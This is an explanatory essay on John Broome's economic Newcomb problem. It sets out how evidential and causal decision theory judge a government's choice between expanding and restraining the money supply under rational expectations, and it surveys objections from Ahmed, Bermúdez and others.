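# Broome's economic Newcomb problem: government policy and inflation expectations

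## What is Newcomb's problem, and why might a government face one?

Broome's economic Newcomb problem is a case in decision theory, the study of how a rational agent should choose. In 1989 the economist and philosopher John Broome described a government that must either expand the money supply or hold it steady, while the public tries to predict which it will do. Broome argued that the government does better by expanding, whatever the public expects. But the public usually foresees an expansion, and an expected expansion causes inflation without adding jobs. Philosophers had been debating a choice with this structure, known as Newcomb's problem, for twenty years, mostly through science-fiction examples. Broome suggested that economic policy provides a practical example.

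### Two boxes and a prediction

William Newcomb, a physicist at the Livermore laboratory in California, invented the problem around 1960, and the philosopher Robert Nozick published it in 1969. You face two closed boxes. The first contains $1,000, and the second contains either $1 million or nothing. You may take both boxes or only the second. A being with an excellent record of predicting people's choices, including choices in this same situation, has already predicted yours. It put the million in the second box if it predicted that you would take only that box, and left it empty if it predicted that you would take both. You know all this, and nothing you do now will change what the boxes contain.

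| | The million is in the second box | The second box is empty |
|---|---|---|
| Take only the second box | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

Nozick gave no figure for the being's accuracy and asked readers only to have enormous confidence in it. Schmidtz and Wright (2008), in *What Nozick Did for Decision Theory*, put it at 90 percent for the sake of calculation; Slate's *Thinking Inside the Boxes* (2002) uses 99 percent. At 99 percent, someone who takes only the second box can expect, on average,

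0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × $0 = $990,000,

and someone who takes both can expect

0.99 × $1,000 + 0.01 × $1,001,000 = $11,000.

So it looks as though you should leave the $1,000 behind. With these prizes, the being only has to predict slightly better than a coin toss. If it predicts correctly with probability *p*, whichever choice you make, the expected payoff is $1,000,000*p* from taking one box and $1,001,000 − $1,000,000*p* from taking both. One box has the higher expected payoff when *p* is above 0.5005.

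The argument for taking both boxes does not use these sums. If the million is there, taking both boxes gives you $1,001,000 instead of $1,000,000. If it is not, taking both gives you $1,000 instead of nothing. Either way, you are $1,000 better off with both. Decision theorists say that one option *dominates* another if it gives a better result in every state, provided the choice cannot affect which state holds. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* gives the example of a student who ignores this condition, reasoning that studying is wasted effort whether the student is going to pass or fail. The student's argument fails because studying changes the chance of passing, whereas taking both boxes does not change whether the million is there.

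Philosophers have developed the two arguments into general theories. According to *evidential decision theory* (EDT), you should choose the option that would be the best news to learn you had chosen. EDT weights each outcome by the probability of the relevant state *given that* you choose the option, as in the sums above, which gave $990,000 for one box and $11,000 for two. According to *causal decision theory* (CDT), you should choose the option that you expect to bring about the best results, holding fixed what your choice cannot affect. Let *q* be your probability, before you choose, that the million is in the box. Your choice cannot affect whether it is there, so CDT uses the same *q* for both options. Taking one box is worth $1,000,000*q* and taking both is worth $1,000,000*q* + $1,000, so taking both is better by $1,000 whatever *q* is.

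In ordinary life the theories rarely disagree. Studying is evidence that you will pass an exam because it helps you pass. The theories disagree when an act is a sign of something good that it does nothing to bring about, and Nozick thought the sign should carry no weight in such cases. He explained why in a reply to readers' letters, printed in Martin Gardner's *Reflections on Newcomb's problem* (1974) in *Scientific American*. Suppose someone's father was either S, who carried a gene that kills in middle age and also inclines people towards scholarship, or T, who did not. The person would somewhat prefer an academic career to playing professional baseball, but becoming an academic would be evidence of having S for a father, and hence of an early death. Nozick called it "perfectly wild" to choose baseball for that reason, since nobody can choose a father by choosing a career. He also warned,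 rightly, that a clear case does not settle an unclear one merely by resembling it. Anyone who makes the comparison must still explain why Newcomb's problem seems so much harder.

Wolfgang Schwarz's textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* gives a more direct argument for taking two boxes. A friend who could see into the second box and wanted you to have as much money as possible would want you to take both, whether the second box was full or empty. You know what the friend would advise without hearing it, so you may as well act on it. The usual reply is that people who take one box leave with a million dollars, unlike those who take two. Defenders of CDT accept this but deny that it bears on the choice. They say that the one-boxers were lucky in the boxes the being set before them, and that each could have had another $1,000 by taking both.

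People still disagree about whether to take one box or both. Of the first 148 readers who wrote to *Scientific American*, 89 favoured one box and 37 favoured both. Among the professional philosophers who answered the PhilPapers survey in 2020, 39 percent preferred two boxes and 31 percent one. As the threshold of 0.5005 shows, a modestly accurate predictor is enough to create the problem, provided that it makes its forecast first and the stakes are right. This weakens the objection that the problem can be dismissed because no near-infallible predictor exists. It also makes the problem relevant to governments, since many people forecast what governments will do for a living.

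### Why only a surprise creates jobs

A central bank can expand the money supply by buying bonds from the public with newly created money. The extra spending eventually raises prices. In the kind of economic theory Broome's case draws on, whether it also raises employment depends on what people expected when they set wages.

Suppose a firm and a union both expect prices to rise by 2 percent over the coming year, and sign a contract that raises wages by 2 percent. The government then expands the money supply, and prices rise by 6 percent. The firm charges 6 percent more for its goods and pays its workers only 2 percent more. Measured against what the firm sells, labour has become nearly 4 percent cheaper, so the firm takes on more workers. Now suppose that both sides had seen the expansion coming. The union would have asked for 6 percent, and the firm, expecting to charge 6 percent more, could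 have agreed to it. Labour would cost just what it did before, and the firm would have no new reason to hire. All that the expansion would leave behind is higher prices. (If the two sides agree on 6 percent and prices then rise by only 2, labour becomes dearer and the firm cuts jobs.)

The economists Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott, in *Rules Rather than Discretion* (1977), put the relationship into one line:

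*u* = λ(*xᵉ* − *x*) + *u\**

Here *u* is unemployment, *x* is actual inflation, *xᵉ* is the inflation that people expected, λ is a positive constant, and *u\** is the "natural" rate of unemployment. In this equation, inflation affects unemployment only through the gap between actual and expected inflation. When the two are the same, unemployment equals *u\**, whether prices are stable or rising by 10 percent a year.

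The Minneapolis Fed, one of the regional banks that make up the American central bank, explained the same idea to general readers in an essay of the late 1970s. The essay extended the point from wages to interest rates. Lenders who foresee inflation charge a premium for it, so foreseen inflation does not make borrowing cheap either. The essay also described an experiment by Paul Anderson, an economist at the bank, on a small statistical model of the American economy. The simulation began with unemployment at 5.8 percent and inflation at 2 percent, and let the money supply grow by 6 percent a year. In the original model, where people's expectations trail behind events, unemployment fell almost to 4 percent within five quarters, with about half a percentage point of extra inflation. Anderson then made people's price expectations agree with the model's own predictions. Unemployment was still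 around 5 percent after five quarters, and inflation had reached 8.5 percent. Because Anderson supplied the assumptions about expectations, the exercise cannot establish which one is true, but it does show how much of the apparent trade-off between unemployment and inflation depended on people failing to look ahead.

Economists now hold a milder version of this doctrine. Course notes from Reed College (2019) report that few of them still believe that expected changes in the money supply have no real effects. In his 1995 *Nobel Lecture*, Robert Lucas conceded that the influence of money on employment still lacked a fully satisfactory explanation. He said the finding that survived from the research of the 1970s was that expected monetary expansions do not stimulate employment the way unexpected ones do. Broome's case requires only this difference between expected and unexpected expansions.

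### What "rational expectations" requires

The assumption Anderson built into the model is called *rational expectations*, a term the economist John Muth introduced in 1961. It means that people forecast policy and prices using all the information they have, without systematic error. Thomas Sargent, in an entry for the encyclopedia Econlib, gives the basic reason to believe it, which is that better forecasts earn people more money, and someone who has to forecast the same price repeatedly will tend to stop making avoidable mistakes.

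Forecasts "without systematic error" can still be wrong every time. If a central bank tossed a fair coin every year and produced no inflation on heads and 10 percent on tails, the rational forecast would be 5 percent every year, and it would always be wrong. But it would satisfy the assumption, because the errors would average out to zero and nobody could have predicted their direction. Economists test the assumption by checking whether forecasters' errors were predictable from what the forecasters knew at the time, as Runkle and Keane explain in *Are Economic Forecasts Rational?*. Kydland and Prescott used the assumption while admitting that its truth was still open to debate.

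Learning that the coin-tossing bank has chosen inflation gives you no evidence about what the public expected, because the public expected 5 percent in any case. A Newcomb problem needs a public that tends to expect expansion when expansion is coming and restraint when restraint is coming. Rational expectations alone do not guarantee this, but they make it likely wherever a government's choices follow from things that other people can observe. Kydland and Prescott argue that private citizens, or the experts they hire, know about as much about the economy as the policymaker does and know something of the policymaker's aims, so their forecasts will bear some relation to the policy even though they do not predict it perfectly. Not every worker has to be a forecaster, since according to the Minneapolis Fed essay it is enough in a wage negotiation if the union's leaders have an informed view.

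### The best plan and the best act

Even if the public can predict moderately well what the government will do, the government may not promise stable prices and keep the promise. Kydland and Prescott attribute this to *time inconsistency*, meaning that the best plan to announce beforehand is no longer the best thing to do when the time comes to act.

Their simplest example concerns a flood plain. Suppose it would be best for everyone if nobody built houses there, but once houses are standing, it is worth paying for dams and levees to protect them. The government would do best to announce that it will never build the levees. If people believed this, they would stay away. But they know what the government will want to do once the houses are up, so they build, and then the government builds the levees. Patents work similarly. The promise of a patent encourages the inventor, but once the invention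 exists, society would gain by letting everyone copy it.

Monetary policy has the same structure. Before firms and workers sign their contracts, the government's best plan is to keep prices stable, because if they believed it would, they would agree on low wage increases. Once the contracts are signed, a little surprise inflation would raise employment, so the government has a reason to break its promise. Firms and workers foresee this, and they expect inflation high enough that the government would not accept still higher prices for a few more jobs. The government then produces the inflation they expected. Unemployment is no lower than it would have been with stable prices, and inflation is higher.

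Economists call this way of making policy *discretion*. The government chooses afresh each period and takes the public's expectations as already fixed. The alternative is *commitment*, or binding future policy before the public forms its expectations. Nobody has to be foolish or short-sighted to produce the bad result under discretion. "It is hard to fault a policymaker acting consistently," Kydland and Prescott write, where "consistently" means doing what is best at each moment given the current situation. Nor does anyone have to be greedy. Nancy Stokey (2003), in *"Rules vs. Discretion" After Twenty-Five Years*, stresses that the trouble arises even in a society of identical households, whose interests don't conflict. The Nobel Prize (2004) committee, which honoured Kydland and Prescott partly for this paper, thought the lesson applied to many other policies, including taxes.

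The public's forecast corresponds to the predictor's, and the wage contracts correspond to the second box, which the predictor has filled or left empty before the chooser arrives. A government's decision to expand does not change those contracts, but it is evidence that they already allow for the expansion.

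## What is Broome's case, and what should the government do?

Economists noticed the resemblance between monetary policy and Newcomb's problem before Broome did. In *Rational expectations of government policy*, published in the *Southern Economic Journal*, Frydman, O'Driscoll and Schotter (1982) compared a government whose public foresees its policy to the person choosing between one box and two. The government chooses its policy in response to what people have already done, but people acted in anticipation of that policy, so they may already have cancelled its effect.

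The three economists connected this with Kydland and Prescott's result that a government which cannot bind itself ends up with a worse policy than the one it would have liked to announce. The connection matters because Kydland and Prescott had ruled out the most obvious explanations of the failure. Their policymaker pursues an agreed and unchanging aim, and knows the size and timing of each measure's effects. The remaining question is how such a policymaker should choose. Kydland and Prescott took for granted that a policymaker with discretion will do whatever is best given the expectations people already hold, but by 1982 philosophers had been arguing for over a decade about whether it is rational to choose that way.

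Broome (1989), in *An economic Newcomb problem*, brought the case to philosophers. The abstract describes the theory of rational expectations as providing "a perfect example of a practical Newcomb problem". The problem is practical because the predictors are firms, unions and lenders, who only have to be moderately good at predicting, rather than a super-intelligent being. Sugden (1991), surveying theories of rational choice for the *Economic Journal*, gave Newcomb's original problem only a footnote. He found its super-intelligent being fantastic, and thought the problem's relationship to economics was less obvious than that of another puzzle, in which a billionaire pays people for sincerely intending to drink a toxin.

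### The four outcomes

Broome presented the case again in *Bolker-Jeffrey Expected Utility Theory and Axiomatic Utilitarianism* (1990), a longer paper for economists, with a table of outcomes and an opinion about what the government ought to do. The table below is his, but the numbers come from *Newcomb dilemma in development management* (Ziegler, 2020) and represent how much a central bank might value each outcome.

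| | The public expects no expansion | The public expects expansion |
|---|---|---|
| Do not expand | No change (9) | Depression (0) |
| Expand | Increased employment (10) | Inflation (1) |

*No change.* Prices stay stable, as people expected, and employment remains at its natural level.

*Increased employment.* The expansion comes as a surprise, so firms take on more workers. Prices also rise, which the label leaves out, so ranking this outcome first assumes that the extra jobs are worth the higher prices.

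*Inflation.* Wages and interest rates already allow for the expansion, so only prices go up.

*Depression.* Wages allow for inflation that never comes, so firms cut jobs. Borrowers are also in trouble, since the interest they agreed to pay allows for it too. (Ziegler calls this outcome a recession.)

The argument from dominance compares the two policies within each column. If the public expects restraint, expansion increases employment, while restraint changes nothing. If the public expects expansion, expansion produces inflation, while restraint produces a depression, which is worse. A government may therefore be tempted to expand either because it wants a boom or because it fears what restraint would do to an economy that has prepared for inflation.

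Restraint corresponds to taking one box in Newcomb's problem, with no change matching the $1,000,000 and depression matching the empty box. Expansion corresponds to taking both boxes, with inflation matching the $1,000 and increased employment matching the $1,001,000. In both problems, the chooser gets the outcome they most want only if the predictor is wrong.

### What the two theories favour

Broome put no figure on the public's skill. He wrote only that people will "probably" have predicted what the government does. Ziegler supposed that they are right 70 percent of the time. EDT weights each outcome by its probability given the act, so at 70 percent the two policies are worth

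restraint: 0.7 × 9 + 0.3 × 0 = 6.3

expansion: 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 10 = 3.7

and EDT favours restraint by a wide margin. Ziegler himself compared 6.3 with 3, which is what expansion gets from the increased-employment outcome alone. The comparison should include the 0.7 from inflation as well. The omission does not alter the answer here, though with a public that was right 54 percent of the time it would.

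For any forecast accuracy *p*, restraint is worth 9*p* and expansion is worth *p* + 10(1 − *p*). Restraint comes out ahead when

*p*/(1 − *p*) > (10 − 0)/(9 − 1) = 1.25,

that is, when *p* is above about 0.56. The top of the fraction is the gap between the two outcomes in which the public is wrong, and the bottom is the gap between the two in which it is right. Because increased employment is the best outcome and depression the worst, the top is always the larger number, and the public always has to do better than a coin toss.

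How much better depends on the values of the four outcomes, not just their ranking. Suppose a government minds inflation less and values it at 5 instead of 1. The threshold rises to 0.71. At 70 percent accuracy, expansion is worth 6.5 and restraint 6.3, so EDT favours expansion too. The threshold also rises to 0.71 if inflation stays at 1 but the government minds a depression more and values it at −10. In both cases the theories agree at 70 percent accuracy, so the government has no Newcomb problem even though it ranks the outcomes exactly as Broome does. The threshold for Newcomb's boxes was 0.5005 because $1,000 is so little compared with $1 million. The payoffs in monetary policy are less lopsided, so the predictor must be more accurate for the theories to disagree.

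Using the single figure *p* also assumes that the public is as good at foreseeing restraint as at foreseeing expansion. Let *r* be the probability that the public expected restraint if the government restrains, and *e* the probability that it expected expansion if the government expands. With the original values, EDT favours restraint when *r* + *e* is above 10/9, or about 1.11. If a cynical public always expects expansion, then *e* = 1 and *r* = 0. The sum is 1, so EDT favours expansion, because the government's choice is no evidence of what people expected. If the public instead foresees 90 percent of expansions and only half the cases of restraint, EDT favours restraint, which is worth 4.5, compared with 1.9 for expansion.

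CDT needs none of these figures. Let *q* be the government's probability, before it decides, that the public expects restraint. The public has already formed its expectations, so *q* is the same for both policies:

restraint: 9*q* + 0 × (1 − *q*) = 9*q*

expansion: 10*q* + 1 × (1 − *q*) = 9*q* + 1

Expansion is better by exactly 1 whatever *q* is. (The difference is constant only because Ziegler's numbers make the gain from expanding equal in both columns. With other numbers it would vary, but the ranking guarantees that it would stay positive.)

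So a government that follows CDT expands and usually gets inflation, while one that follows EDT holds steady and usually gets stable prices. The philosopher Arif Ahmed rejects this contrast. He thinks a government's own choice gives it no new evidence about what the public expects. Broome accepted the contrast and asked which theory gives the right answer.

### Better to restrain, right to expand

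Broome discussed EDT in the form that the philosopher Richard Jeffrey gave it, for which Ethan Bolker supplied the axioms. In the Bolker-Jeffrey theory, every proposition that might be true has a utility, including a proposition about what the government does. Let A be "the government expands" and B "the public expected it to expand". Then

U(A) = U(A and B) × P(B given A) + U(A and not B) × P(not B given A).

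With the values above, this is the sum that gave 3.7. The formula does not distinguish cases where A causes B from cases where A is merely a sign of B. Broome thought this was a serious fault in a guide to action. Discussing a similar case, a prisoners' dilemma between twins who think alike, he wrote that the theory "seems to have muddled evidence with cause". He also thought such cases were common. A purely self-interested person deciding whether to join a union will get the benefits the union wins either way, and can save the dues by staying out. But if that person is much like everyone else, joining would be evidence that many others will join, so the Bolker-Jeffrey theory seems to favour joining.

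On monetary policy, Broome sided with dominance and held that the government ought to expand. He gave little argument for this beyond the table and the remark that most authors who had considered the time-inconsistency problem agreed. Their agreement supports him less than it might appear to. Kydland and Prescott did hold that a policymaker who expands under discretion is hard to fault, but they advised taking the discretion away. Someone can predict that governments will expand, and design institutions around that prediction, without believing that expansion is the rational choice. Broome also left room for a defence of the theory he was criticising, since Jeffrey and Ellery Eells had each proposed ways for it to reach the same answer as dominance.

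Broome did not want to abandon the Bolker-Jeffrey theory, because he thought it was sound as a theory of valuation even though it goes wrong as a theory of decision. Suppose the finance minister hears, on the morning before the central bank's decision, that the bank will hold the money supply steady. The minister has good reason to be pleased, because the news suggests that the public was expecting restraint and that prices will probably be stable. Broome held that in "a natural sense" it would be *better* if the government did not expand the money supply, and that the theory measures this sense of "better".

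This let him say that the government ought to expand and that it would be better if it didn't. He distinguished two senses of "prefer" in the same way. In the *decisional* sense, a rational government prefers the act it ought to choose, which is expansion. In the *valuational* sense, it prefers the act whose occurrence would be better, which is restraint. Broome added that causal decision theory (CDT) cannot recognise the valuational sense. That is true of the quantity CDT uses to rank acts, but a follower of CDT can still work out the 6.3 and the 3.7, and be as pleased as the minister, without using those figures to choose.

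Broome needed the distinction for a paper about a theorem that the economist John Harsanyi proved in 1955. Roughly, if each person's preferences and society's preferences obey expected utility theory, and society prefers whatever everyone prefers, then social value is a sum of individual utilities. Broome wanted to know whether the theorem holds in the Bolker-Jeffrey theory, but the Newcomb cases threatened to discredit that theory. He answered that Harsanyi's theorem concerns how good things are for people, so it requires a theory of valuation.

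He also had a reason to like the feature that causes the trouble. In rival theories, such as Leonard Savage's, people have to rank gambles that could not exist, like one in which a coin toss settles tomorrow's weather. In the Bolker-Jeffrey theory, they rank only possibilities as they believe the world to be, along with everything that tends to accompany them. The government therefore ranks monetary restraint together with the public's expectation of it, since the two tend to occur together.

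It is less clear whether Broome had the distinction in mind when he wrote the 1989 *Analysis* paper, since its abstract only classifies the case as a Newcomb problem. A change of mind is unlikely, because the *Review of Economic Studies* first received the longer 1990 paper in July 1987 and accepted the final version in October 1989. The longer paper cites another of Broome's 1989 works for a fuller account of the two senses of "prefer". The citation comes in a discussion of social preferences, so the work is probably "Should social preferences be consistent?", which Broome (2023) lists under 1989 in *Publications to 5 July 2023*. The 1990 paper is therefore the safer source for the view that restraint is better but expansion is right.

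### Can the better act be the wrong one to choose?

When someone lacks information, the act they should choose can differ from the act that would be best. A traveller who knows that one of two short roads is flooded, but not which, may do well to take a long third road, although the unflooded short road would have been better. If the traveller found out which road was flooded, the best act and the one to choose would be the same.

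Broome's case is different. Suppose that an hour before its decision the government receives a sealed envelope containing an accurate survey of what the public expects. If the survey shows that people expect restraint, restraint will be worth 9 and expansion 10. If it shows that they expect expansion, restraint will be worth 0 and expansion 1. The government therefore knows before it opens the envelope that it will then rate expansion higher, in both the valuational and the decisional sense. Yet while the envelope is sealed, it rates restraint higher, at 6.3 against 3.7. A rating that changes in this predictable way would be a strange measure of how much good an act does, but it is a sensible measure of how welcome news of the act would be, because news of restraint carries information about the public's expectations only until the survey has supplied it.

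In more ordinary cases, too, whether an act is good news can differ from whether it does any good. Learning that you will be taking antibiotics next week is bad news, because it suggests that you will have an infection. By the Bolker-Jeffrey formula, taking antibiotics therefore has a lower utility than not taking them. But hardly anyone would conclude that it would be better, in a natural sense, not to take them. It would be better not to be ill. A critic can say the same about monetary policy. It would be better for the public to expect restraint, but the government's restraint is only a sign that the public expects it.

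Broome could fairly reply, though he did not, that the public's expectations depend on what sort of government it has, while an infection does not depend on how willing you are to take tablets. A government that holds the money supply steady has usually been inclined to do so for some time, and people have noticed and set wages accordingly. Someone who says "it would be better if the government held back" may be thinking of that whole course of events, which is better than the usual one in which a government expands the money supply. This seems to me the most plausible reading of the remark. But on this reading the better thing is a history, or a kind of government, and the decision to hold back is only its last step, which makes things worse if everything before it is held fixed.

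A further difficulty is that Broome accepted that the point of valuing things is ultimately to supply reasons for deciding one way or another. In many cases where people ought not to do what would be best, something outside the valuation explains why, such as a promise or somebody's rights. Nothing outside the valuation can explain it here, because only jobs and prices matter in the example and the valuation already counts them. If restraint comes out best and the government should still expand, the valuation has supplied no usable reason. The same worry affects Broome's later work on cost-benefit analysis. According to Broome's abstract of a 1994 paper, the aim of such analysis should be to find the best of the available options, not the option that ought to come about. If "best" had its 1990 meaning there, an analyst would have to report that restraint was the best monetary policy, and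 the government would still be right to expand.

Broome's answer was that the connection between valuation and decision "need not be immediate". He had in mind a government that calculates how good various alternatives would be for its people before it decides anything. This is easier to see if one party makes the valuation and another makes the decision. Suppose a parliament is choosing between two candidates to run the central bank, one certain to hold the money supply steady and the other certain to expand it. The public sees who is appointed and then forecasts the new governor's policy with 70 percent accuracy. The two appointments are worth 6.3 and 3.7 to the parliament, and CDT gives the same figures as EDT because the choice of governor affects what the public will expect. These figures are what the parliament needs to choose a governor, but they are no use to the governor, who acts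 after the public has formed its expectations and so faces the other pair of figures, 9*q* and 9*q* + 1.

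## Is it a real Newcomb problem?

The calculation that favoured restraint, 6.3 against 3.7, is based on the public's forecasting record. But before it decides, the government has also seen the unemployment figures, the latest wage settlements and its own minutes. Under EDT, the government should weight each outcome by its probability given the policy *and everything else it knows*. If its choice gives it no further evidence about what the public expected, EDT and CDT recommend the same policy, and the government does not face a Newcomb problem.

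Ahmed, in *Evidence, Decision and Causality* (2014), thinks this is the government's real position. The book defends EDT, and the argument supports that defence by removing a case in which EDT had seemed to give bad advice.

### Forecasting from shared evidence

Ahmed calls the case "Expand or Contract?". As Ziegler reports the argument, people forecast inflation from evidence such as published statistics, ministers' speeches and the behaviour of earlier governments. The government has all of this evidence too, and more. So it could already have learned from the forecasters' evidence anything that its choice might suggest about the forecast.

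Let *K* be everything the government knows just before it chooses. The claim is then that

P(public expected restraint, given restraint and *K*) = P(public expected restraint, given expansion and *K*).

This probability, *q*, can be high or low, provided it is the same on both sides. EDT's sums are then the same as CDT's, with expansion better by 1. Philosophers say that *K* *screens off* the choice from the forecast.

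This is compatible with the public being right 70 percent of the time. Suppose people expect expansion whenever unemployment is high and restraint whenever it is low, and governments have made 100 decisions, half in each kind of year.

| | High unemployment (public expects expansion) | Low unemployment (public expects restraint) | Average value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restrain | 15 times: depression (0) | 35 times: no change (9) | 6.3 |
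| Expand | 35 times: inflation (1) | 15 times: increased employment (10) | 3.7 |

The public forecast 70 of the 100 decisions correctly and was equally accurate for both policies. Someone who knew only which policy a government had chosen should be glad if it was restraint. The government, however, sees the unemployment figure before it chooses. Restraint then yields 0 instead of 1 if unemployment is high, and 9 instead of 10 if it is low. Restraint has the better average only because governments usually restrained in years when people expected them to.

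Ziegler overstates the conclusion by writing that increased employment and inflation must be equally probable if the government expands. In the example, one of the two is certain in every case, and EDT still favours expansion. For EDT to favour expansion, it is enough that the probability of a given forecast is the same under both policies.

The argument does not require the public to forecast well. According to the newsletter article *Why the Rational Expectations Hypothesis Does Not Characterize Rational Expectations*, professional forecasters make systematic errors that they could have reduced by using information available at the time. These errors are a problem for the economic theory behind the case, but a government that knows what information the forecasters used and how they tend to misread it can still work out what they expected.

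### The smoker's urge

An older version of this reasoning concerns smoking. Suppose that smoking does not cause cancer, but that a gene causes both cancer and a tendency to smoke. Smoking would then be evidence of the gene, so EDT seems to imply that people who would enjoy a cigarette should refuse it, even though refusing would not protect them. According to the *tickle defence*, the gene presumably makes people smoke by giving them an urge, or "tickle". Anyone who feels the urge already has evidence of the gene, and smoking adds no more, so EDT permits them to smoke. Ellery Eells developed a version of this reply. In a review of *Newcomb's Problem*, edited by Arif Ahmed, Gallow notes that Eells meant it to defend EDT rather than to show that Newcomb problems don't exist.

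The smoker's urge and the government's data play the same role, since each is already known to the chooser and accounts for the whole correlation. A government can look up the unemployment rate, whereas a smoker has to introspect, so the economic version seems safer in this respect. But people also base their forecasts on their opinion of the government itself, including how much it dislikes inflation and whether it gives in to pressure before elections. A government has all the evidence behind those forecasts only if it knows its own character at least as well as outsiders do.

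In *Realistic Newcomb Problems (EDC, ch.4)*, Wolfgang Schwarz doubts that rational choosers need to know their own beliefs and desires. Decision theory requires only that people choose what is best by the beliefs and desires they actually have, and he points out that someone could do that reliably without being able to say what those were. Ahmed had suggested that smokers would discover their desire to smoke as they deliberated and became confident that they were going to smoke. Schwarz replies that this comes too late, because smoking is still bad news while the smokers are undecided, and once they are certain, they have stopped comparing the options. Huttegger, in *Reconciling Evidential and Causal Decision Theory*, argues that some processes of rational deliberation do make the tickle defence work, though he calls the proposal modest.

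José Luis Bermúdez in effect rejects Schwarz's starting point in "Does Newcomb's Problem Actually Exist?" (2018). In a passage quoted in thiagovscoelho's *Against Newcomb* (2025), he says that Newcomb's problem is meant to be a dilemma for the person in it. That person must be able to work out what both theories recommend, and so must know their own probabilities and utilities. It is not enough for an outsider to notice that the theories disagree.

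Even if Bermúdez is right about this, a government may know that it values the outcomes at 10, 9, 1 and 0 and still not know what it will do, because it may be undecided between the arguments from dominance and expected value. If forecasters have read the finance minister's old lectures on decision theory and can tell which argument the government will accept, its choice will give it new evidence about what they expected. Neal (2026), in *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two*, makes a similar point about the original problem, where much of the predictor's skill presumably lies in foreseeing how each person will go about deciding, which people can't tell just from knowing their own desires.

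### When outsiders know more

Ziegler thinks Ahmed may be right about central banks but not about business. In Ziegler's imaginary example, Toyota is deciding whether to develop electric cars and would gain most by surprising its rivals. One rival, Tesla, entered the field earlier and has already run into the pitfalls. So Toyota does not have all of Tesla's evidence, and its own decision could be a clue to what Tesla expected.

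Ziegler's example is incomplete. Tesla may know a lot about batteries that Toyota does not, but those facts alone will not help Tesla predict Toyota's decision, because Toyota cannot act on facts it doesn't have. Tesla needs some extra knowledge of *Toyota*, for example that car makers at this stage nearly always overrate their existing engines. Outsiders could know similar things about a central bank. A bond trader who has followed its policy committee for thirty years may have noticed that it loosens policy whenever bank shares fall, although the members sincerely attribute their votes to the employment figures.

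The members have access to the same thirty years of votes, but they have never looked for the pattern. The government must therefore have worked out what the evidence implies, not just have access to it. If two pupils do the same long division separately, they start with the same information, but the first pupil's answer of 417 is still good evidence that the second got 417 too. Similarly, a union economist may forecast policy by going through the arguments that the governor will go through. The governor cannot know where those arguments lead until he or she has finished going through them, and by then the conclusion is evidence of the forecast.

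According to Schwarz, the only realistic Newcomb problems Ahmed accepts are prisoners' dilemmas, in which two people each do better by betraying the other, whatever the other does. If they think alike, one person's choice is evidence of the other's. Monetary policy would be closer to these cases if a union economist reasoned like the governor.

Still, a slight dependence would not be enough to make this a Newcomb problem. Given everything in *K*, EDT favours restraint only if the government's probability that people expected restraint is more than 1/9 (about 11 percentage points) higher given restraint than given expansion. For a government that knows only the public's 70 percent record, the difference is 40 points (70 percent versus 30). Ahmed's conclusion therefore holds if the government's other knowledge reduces this difference to 11 points or less. In Newcomb's original problem, the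 agent's other knowledge would have to remove almost all of the difference, because a tenth of a percentage point is enough to make the theories disagree.

### Looking at the forecast directly

A government could also find out directly what the forecasters predict, without examining their evidence. Gallow explains that, in Bermúdez's view, people in realistic cases can get whatever information is readily available about the prediction before they choose, and they then learn nothing new about it from their choice. thiagovscoelho reports that Bermúdez applies this kind of reasoning to the money supply as well as to smoking.

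Central banks fit the description fairly well. They survey households, firms and professional forecasters about future prices. They can also estimate how much inflation investors expect by comparing the yields on ordinary government bonds with those on bonds whose payments rise with inflation. They can read many of the wage contracts that correspond to the second box. Their surveys are imperfect and public, unlike the accurate survey that Broome's government received in a sealed envelope.

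The accuracy of such surveys matters. Suppose that, without the survey, the government's choice would still shift its probability for what the public expects by the full 40 points. A survey that identifies the public's expectation correctly 90 percent of the time, with errors unrelated to policy, reduces the shift to 16 points, and EDT still favours restraint. At 95 percent accuracy, the shift falls just below 9 points, and EDT favours expansion. A rough idea of public opinion is therefore not enough for Bermúdez's conclusion if the public is a skilled forecaster. The textbook chapter *Rational Expectations* points out that the people whose expectations matter are numerous and often disagree, so "what the public expects" may be hard to state, let alone measure.

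A chooser can sometimes work out what was predicted without a survey. Neal discusses a story in which an oracle on a game show asks a contestant only whether she is a philosophy graduate student. She is, and she knows that nearly all such students take both boxes. She can therefore infer that the second box is empty before she decides, and Neal concludes that she does not face a Newcomb problem. A government that has expanded the money supply before every election for decades, and knows that the unions have noticed, is in much the same position.

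### How well people foresee policy

Investors do not always foresee what central banks will do. Caballero and Simsek (2019) compared the interest-rate forecasts of the Federal Reserve (the Fed, America's central bank) with those implied by market prices at the time of the same meetings, and found that they often differed. Sastry (2022) used American data since 1995 to test three explanations: the Fed and investors may have different information, investors may misjudge how the Fed reacts to public news, or the two may place different amounts of confidence in the same news. The results ruled out models with only the first explanation or only the second, and suggested that the third plays a significant role. This gives Ahmed some support, because investors who weigh the same news differently are still forecasting from evidence the Fed has, but it does not rule out private information on either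 side.

A better forecasting record would not prove that the government has a Newcomb problem. The public in the table above was right 70 percent of the time, yet the government learned nothing from its own choice about what the public expected. Some successful forecasts also come from the central bank's own announcements. Hetzel's *What Is the Monetary Standard?* (2023) describes how Fed officials tell the public the likely path of interest rates. If traders expect a rate rise because officials told them to, the officials already know why the traders expect it. To find out whether a central bank faces a Newcomb problem, a researcher would have to compare decisions the bank made with the same information and check whether the forecasts still varied with the policy it chose. That would be difficult, because a central bank rarely faces the same situation twice.

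### Grafstein's case for interdependence

The political scientist Robert Grafstein thinks that Newcomb problems are common. His chapter in the same 2018 volume as Bermúdez's essay is titled "Newcomb's Problem is Everyone's Problem", and Spencer, in a review of *Newcomb's Problem*, reads him the same way. In the University of Georgia's *Philosophical Thought Experiment Sheds Light on Why Some Choose to Vote*, Grafstein gives voting as the most notable example. One vote almost never decides an election, but someone who votes has evidence that similar people are voting too.

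Grafstein had applied related ideas to government policy much earlier. In *Rationality in a Political‐Economic Environment* (1997), he built a rational-expectations model in which the government responds to voters' preferences, and those preferences depend on the policies voters live under. In *What Rational Political Actors Can Expect* (2002), he argued that it is rational to maximise expected utility *given one's own act*, which is essentially EDT, and that this explains political behaviour that the standard theory cannot.

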